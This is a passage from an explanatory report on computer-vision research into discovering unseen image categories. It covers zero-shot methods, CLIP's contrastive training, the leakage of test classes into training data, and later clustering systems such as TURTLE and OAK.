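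The survey question sets no accuracy threshold. A human score on the same task would help to set one, but these papers compare their systems with one another, not with people. Han and colleagues write that an adult at a zoo can "effortlessly discover new categories" of animal, and Vaze and colleagues imagine an infant watching the world from a car, but neither example comes with a measurement. A fair comparison would give people a few hundred unlabelled photographs from unfamiliar classes, show them labelled examples of other classes to indicate how specific their groups should be, and score the groups by clustering accuracy. People would probably make mistakes too, such as grouping two similar dog breeds together.

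## CLIP and other models trained on images with text

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP sorted ImageNet photographs into the 1,000 standard classes with 76.2% accuracy. It had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, but it chose from a list of the class names. In 2024, a system that used CLIP's features without a list of names grouped photographs of the same classes with 72.9% accuracy. Both results cover far more classes than the 30-class tests of category discovery, but CLIP had very probably seen pictures of those classes during training.

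### Zero-shot classification before CLIP

Zero-shot classification is older than the survey. The system trains on labelled images of seen classes, then receives a description of each unseen class in place of example pictures. In direct attribute prediction, a method from Lampert and colleagues, the description is a list of properties such as stripes or hooves. Their dataset covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. From images of 40 animals, the system learns to estimate whether a picture shows each attribute. It then assigns each picture of the other ten animals to the class whose list fits best:

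$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

The numerator is the estimated probability that image *x* matches class *c* on attribute *m*. The denominator is how common that value of the attribute is among the training classes, so a match on a rare value counts for more. A system can therefore recognise a zebra by its stripes and hooves without having trained on zebras.

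DeViSE, from 2013, replaced the lists with word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It scores how well an image *x* fits a class *y* by

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \varphi(y)$$

where *θ(x)* is the image's embedding, *φ(y)* is the vector for the class name, and *W* is a table of weights. Training on the seen classes adjusts *W* until the right name scores higher than the wrong ones. The same weights work with any word vector, so the system can also score names for which it had no training images.

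These systems train on labelled images of other classes, as the survey question requires, but they are also given the names of the new classes. Many also accidentally broke the condition that the new classes be unseen, because they took their image embeddings from a network already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, found that those classes included six of the ten test animals, among them the giant panda and the hippopotamus. In another dataset, they included seven of the 12 test classes.

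Xian and colleagues retested the methods on new splits without this overlap. On the animals, DeViSE fell from 72.9% to 54.2%, and direct attribute prediction from 57.1% to 44.1%. On bird species, where only one of the 50 test classes had leaked, DeViSE fell by just over one percentage point. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole drop on the animals, because the new test animals may be harder to recognise. On the dataset with seven leaked classes, DeViSE did better on the new split. But within the old tests, every method was more accurate on the leaked classes than on the others.

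### How CLIP works

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million internet images and their accompanying text instead of a labelled dataset. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Training compares these embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

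At each step, the two networks process a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training adjusts them so that each image is more similar to its own text than to any other text in the batch. The loss for the images is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s \cos(u_i, v_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s \cos(u_i, v_j))}$$

where *uᵢ* is the embedding of image *i*, *vⱼ* is the embedding of text *j*, and *s* is a scale that the model also learns. A second loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training reduces the average of the two.

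To classify pictures, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a canoe." The text network turns the sentences into embeddings, and CLIP assigns each picture to the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. The fraction in the loss also gives probabilities for the classes. Suppose a picture's similarities to the sentences for canoe, paddle and kettle are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. If *s* is 100, the highest value training allows, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

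The wording of the sentences affects the results. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Using the sentence above instead of just the class name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different wordings added another 3.5 points.

Radford and colleagues compare CLIP's 76.2% with 11.5% for Visual N-Grams, a 2017 system which they describe as the only earlier work of this kind on standard datasets. CLIP had ten times as much training data and probably used over 1,000 times as much computation in training. But a smaller CLIP, trained on the same dataset as Visual N-Grams, matched that system's ImageNet score in less than a day on one graphics processor. The larger CLIP also matched the original ResNet-50, which had trained on ImageNet's labelled images.

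### Whether the classes were new to CLIP

The list of class names makes CLIP's task easier than the survey's, because it fixes how many groups there are and how specific they should be. CLIP also learned from captions, whereas the question describes training on a labelled dataset of other classes. Even if both differences are acceptable, the ImageNet classes may not count as "previously unseen".

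The ImageNet classes were almost certainly not new to CLIP. Radford and colleagues built its training set by searching for images whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, including every entry in WordNet, the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. They do not claim that the classes were new. "Zero-shot" usually refers to unseen object categories, but they use it more broadly, for datasets on which the model did not train.

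"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" checked CLIP's training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. This rules out memorised test images as the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy. But CLIP could still have seen thousands of images of a test class, such as canoes, without seeing any of the test images themselves.

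In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how often the test classes themselves appear in training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including ImageNet's class names. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in several public training sets where the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model detected it in the image.

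In the ten CLIP models they trained or obtained for these datasets, accuracy on a concept rose with the logarithm of its count, so each tenfold increase in matching pairs added roughly the same number of percentage points. The pattern also held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets, and for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They ran 40 CLIP models on it, and accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. CLIP's ImageNet score is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on unfamiliar classes. Some of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than rarity, since many small snakes look alike. The study also can't show what happens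 to a class with no training examples, because its logarithmic scale can't include zero.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result on a narrower question. They combined about 200 million web images with ImageNet's training images, removed every web image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training image did, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest.

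For a test using sketches of ImageNet classes, this meant removing 8.3 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. By the paper's estimate, a model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches therefore does not depend mainly on close matches in its training data. But the experiment removed individual images rather than whole classes, and the added ImageNet pictures ensured that every class was present with its name. It shows that CLIP can recognise a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, but the survey milestone requires grouping images of unseen classes.

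One could reply that people have also seen most kinds of object before they sort pictures of them. Radford and colleagues' test on pets lends this some support. Five people matched 3,669 photographs to the names of 37 cat and dog breeds, averaging 53.7% at first and 75.7% after seeing one example of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% given only the names. People also rely on exposure to a breed to name it, so a fair comparison with them should not count all of CLIP's exposure against it.

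But the survey question requires the objects to be previously unseen, and it doesn't compare the system with people. The pet test also measured naming, which is harder than grouping for someone who doesn't know the breeds. A person who has never heard of a Birman may still group three pictures of Birmans together. CLIP also had far more exposure to images than a person gets. Its training involved 12.8 billion image viewings, which Radford and colleagues calculate would take 405 years at one per second.

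### Grouping without names

Later work has largely removed the need for a list of class names, which is one of the objections to CLIP. Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, introduced TURTLE, which receives only unlabelled images and the number of classes. A simple linear classifier can usually separate the classes that people use when it works on the features of large pretrained models, so TURTLE searches for a grouping that linear classifiers can separate by the widest possible margin.

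It starts with an arbitrary grouping and trains a classifier to reproduce it from the features. Then it adjusts the grouping to reduce the classifier's errors, and repeats. TURTLE can do this with several models' features at once, which favours groupings that are easy to separate in all of them. In simplified form, it looks for the grouping *τ* that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x} \ell\big(w_k \phi_k(x),\ \tau(x)\big) - \gamma H(\tau)$$

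where *φₖ(x)* is the embedding of image *x* from model *k*, *wₖ* is the classifier for that model, and *ℓ* measures its error. The term *H(τ)* is larger when the groups are more even in size, and *γ* sets its weight. As in UNO, favouring even groups stops the system from putting every image in one.

TURTLE grouped images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 72.9% clustering accuracy, using features from CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO. That is 5.5 points above the previous best result without labels, and the search took less than five minutes. Gadetsky and colleagues also compared TURTLE with CLIP's usual method on 26 datasets. TURTLE roughly matched CLIP's average accuracy using the same CLIP features, but without the class names that CLIP was given. It was more accurate than CLIP on 15 of the datasets when the DINOv2 features were added.

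The class names therefore matter less than one might expect, though this varies by dataset. In a comparison using a smaller CLIP model with DINOv2, TURTLE scored 99.7% on flowers, against 72.7% for the best of three methods that had the names. On car models, it scored 32.6%, against 62.1% for the best of the three. Two cars of different makes may look more alike than two cars of the same model in different colours, and the system can use the names to work out which differences to group by.

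*VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 clustering methods on CLIP features under the same conditions. On ten ImageNet classes, k-means alone scored 96.0% and the best method 99.2%, leaving little room for improvement. On a set of ImageNet dog breeds, k-means scored 60.3%, the best method that used only images scored 67.2%, and the best that also used text scored 82.4%.

The text-based methods do not receive the class names, but several choose helpful nouns from WordNet, which contains the names of all the ImageNet classes. This gives them less help than a list of the class names would, but more than the survey question describes. Their advantage over image-only methods also varied by dataset. The best text-based method led the best image-only method by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and Hu and colleagues found less consistent gains on large and fine-grained datasets.

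### Learning how to sort from labelled classes

The survey question requires training on labelled images of other classes, which TURTLE and k-means do not do. This makes little difference on ImageNet, because the features of CLIP and DINO already reflect kinds of object. The labels matter when the features allow several reasonable ways to sort the images.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, tested this with OAK, a system from the University of Michigan, the University of California, Berkeley and Bosch. One of their datasets has photographs of people that can be sorted by action, location or mood. Another has computer-generated scenes that can be sorted by colour, texture, shape or number of objects. In each case, OAK receives 16 labelled images for each of half the classes and unlabelled images from all the classes, but is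 not told which property to use. The University of Michigan's *AI system discovers visual categories while adapting to new contexts* gives the example of a garage sale, where a system that has seen only shoes as labelled examples should also find hats and luggage.

OAK leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few trainable inputs, called context tokens, to the image network. These tokens change which parts of a picture affect the embedding. OAK trains them partly with the category discovery method of Vaze and colleagues and partly with class names. It uses a language model to generate names of other classes that might belong with the labelled ones, matches these names to its current groups, and trains the tokens to bring each group closer to its name.

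All the systems in this table use CLIP. The figures are accuracy on the new classes only:

| System | Action (20 new classes) | Location (5) | Mood (2) | Colour (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of CLIP's original features | 53.9% | 71.1% | 78.2% | 13.0% |
| Category discovery | 67.8% | 80.8% | 40.6% | 94.9% |
| CLIP with the true class names | 80.3% | 59.7% | 65.8% | 62.7% |
| OAK | 85.1% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 100.0% |

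The colour results are the most relevant to the milestone. CLIP's original features barely separate the scenes by colour, but they separate the new shapes with 82.8% accuracy. After training on labelled examples of five colours, the category discovery system grouped five other colours almost perfectly. With shape labels instead, the same method scored 99.2% on the new shapes. The scenes were the same in both cases, so the system must have learned from the labels which property to use. The survey question describes this kind of learning, and the ImageNet-100 results of Vaze and colleagues showed little sign of it.

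OAK did less well with labels for texture or for the number of objects, scoring below 50% on the new classes. The mood result highlighted in the university's article is also weaker than it sounds. There were only two new moods, and clustering CLIP's original features came within ten points of OAK, although the article reports a lead of "over 50%" over both CLIP and category discovery. OAK also assumes that the number of new classes is known, and actions and moods are not much like ImageNet's classes.

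### Multimodal language models and invented objects

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can also sort pictures. In one method, IC|TC, a model describes each picture according to a criterion the user chooses, and a language model then sorts the descriptions into named groups. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which the model receives all the pictures together and groups them itself. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with seven billion parameters for the task. The model normally splits each picture into 729 patches, so they averaged the patch features to fit more pictures into its input. The fine-tuned model grouped pictures more accurately than IC|TC, and did better than k-means on pictures with rich semantic content.

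Even so, a language model's input can hold far fewer pictures than the tens of thousands in the ImageNet tests. These models have also been trained on large collections of images and text, so, like CLIP, they may already have seen the kinds of ordinary objects shown in test photographs.

Invented objects avoid most of that doubt. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a dataset of "Kiki-Bouba" concepts, made by giving meaningless words to image generators. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of people and vision-language models, builds each new object from a written specification, with surface details such as "tiny vent-like holes that suggest pressure release but do nothing". The study also warps the objects and degrades the style of the pictures in stages.

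The first dataset tests whether a system can find attributes that distinguish the classes, and the second concerns how people and models apply new names, so neither was designed to test grouping. But the same technique could produce dozens of pictures of each of several hundred invented objects, which a system would then have to group without names. The image generators learned from existing pictures, so features such as spikes and seams would be familiar even if the objects were not. The survey question allows this because it requires new classes, not new textures. The requirement that the classes be similar to ImageNet's is harder to meet, because an invented object that closely resembles a kettle may be a kettle rather than a member of a new class.
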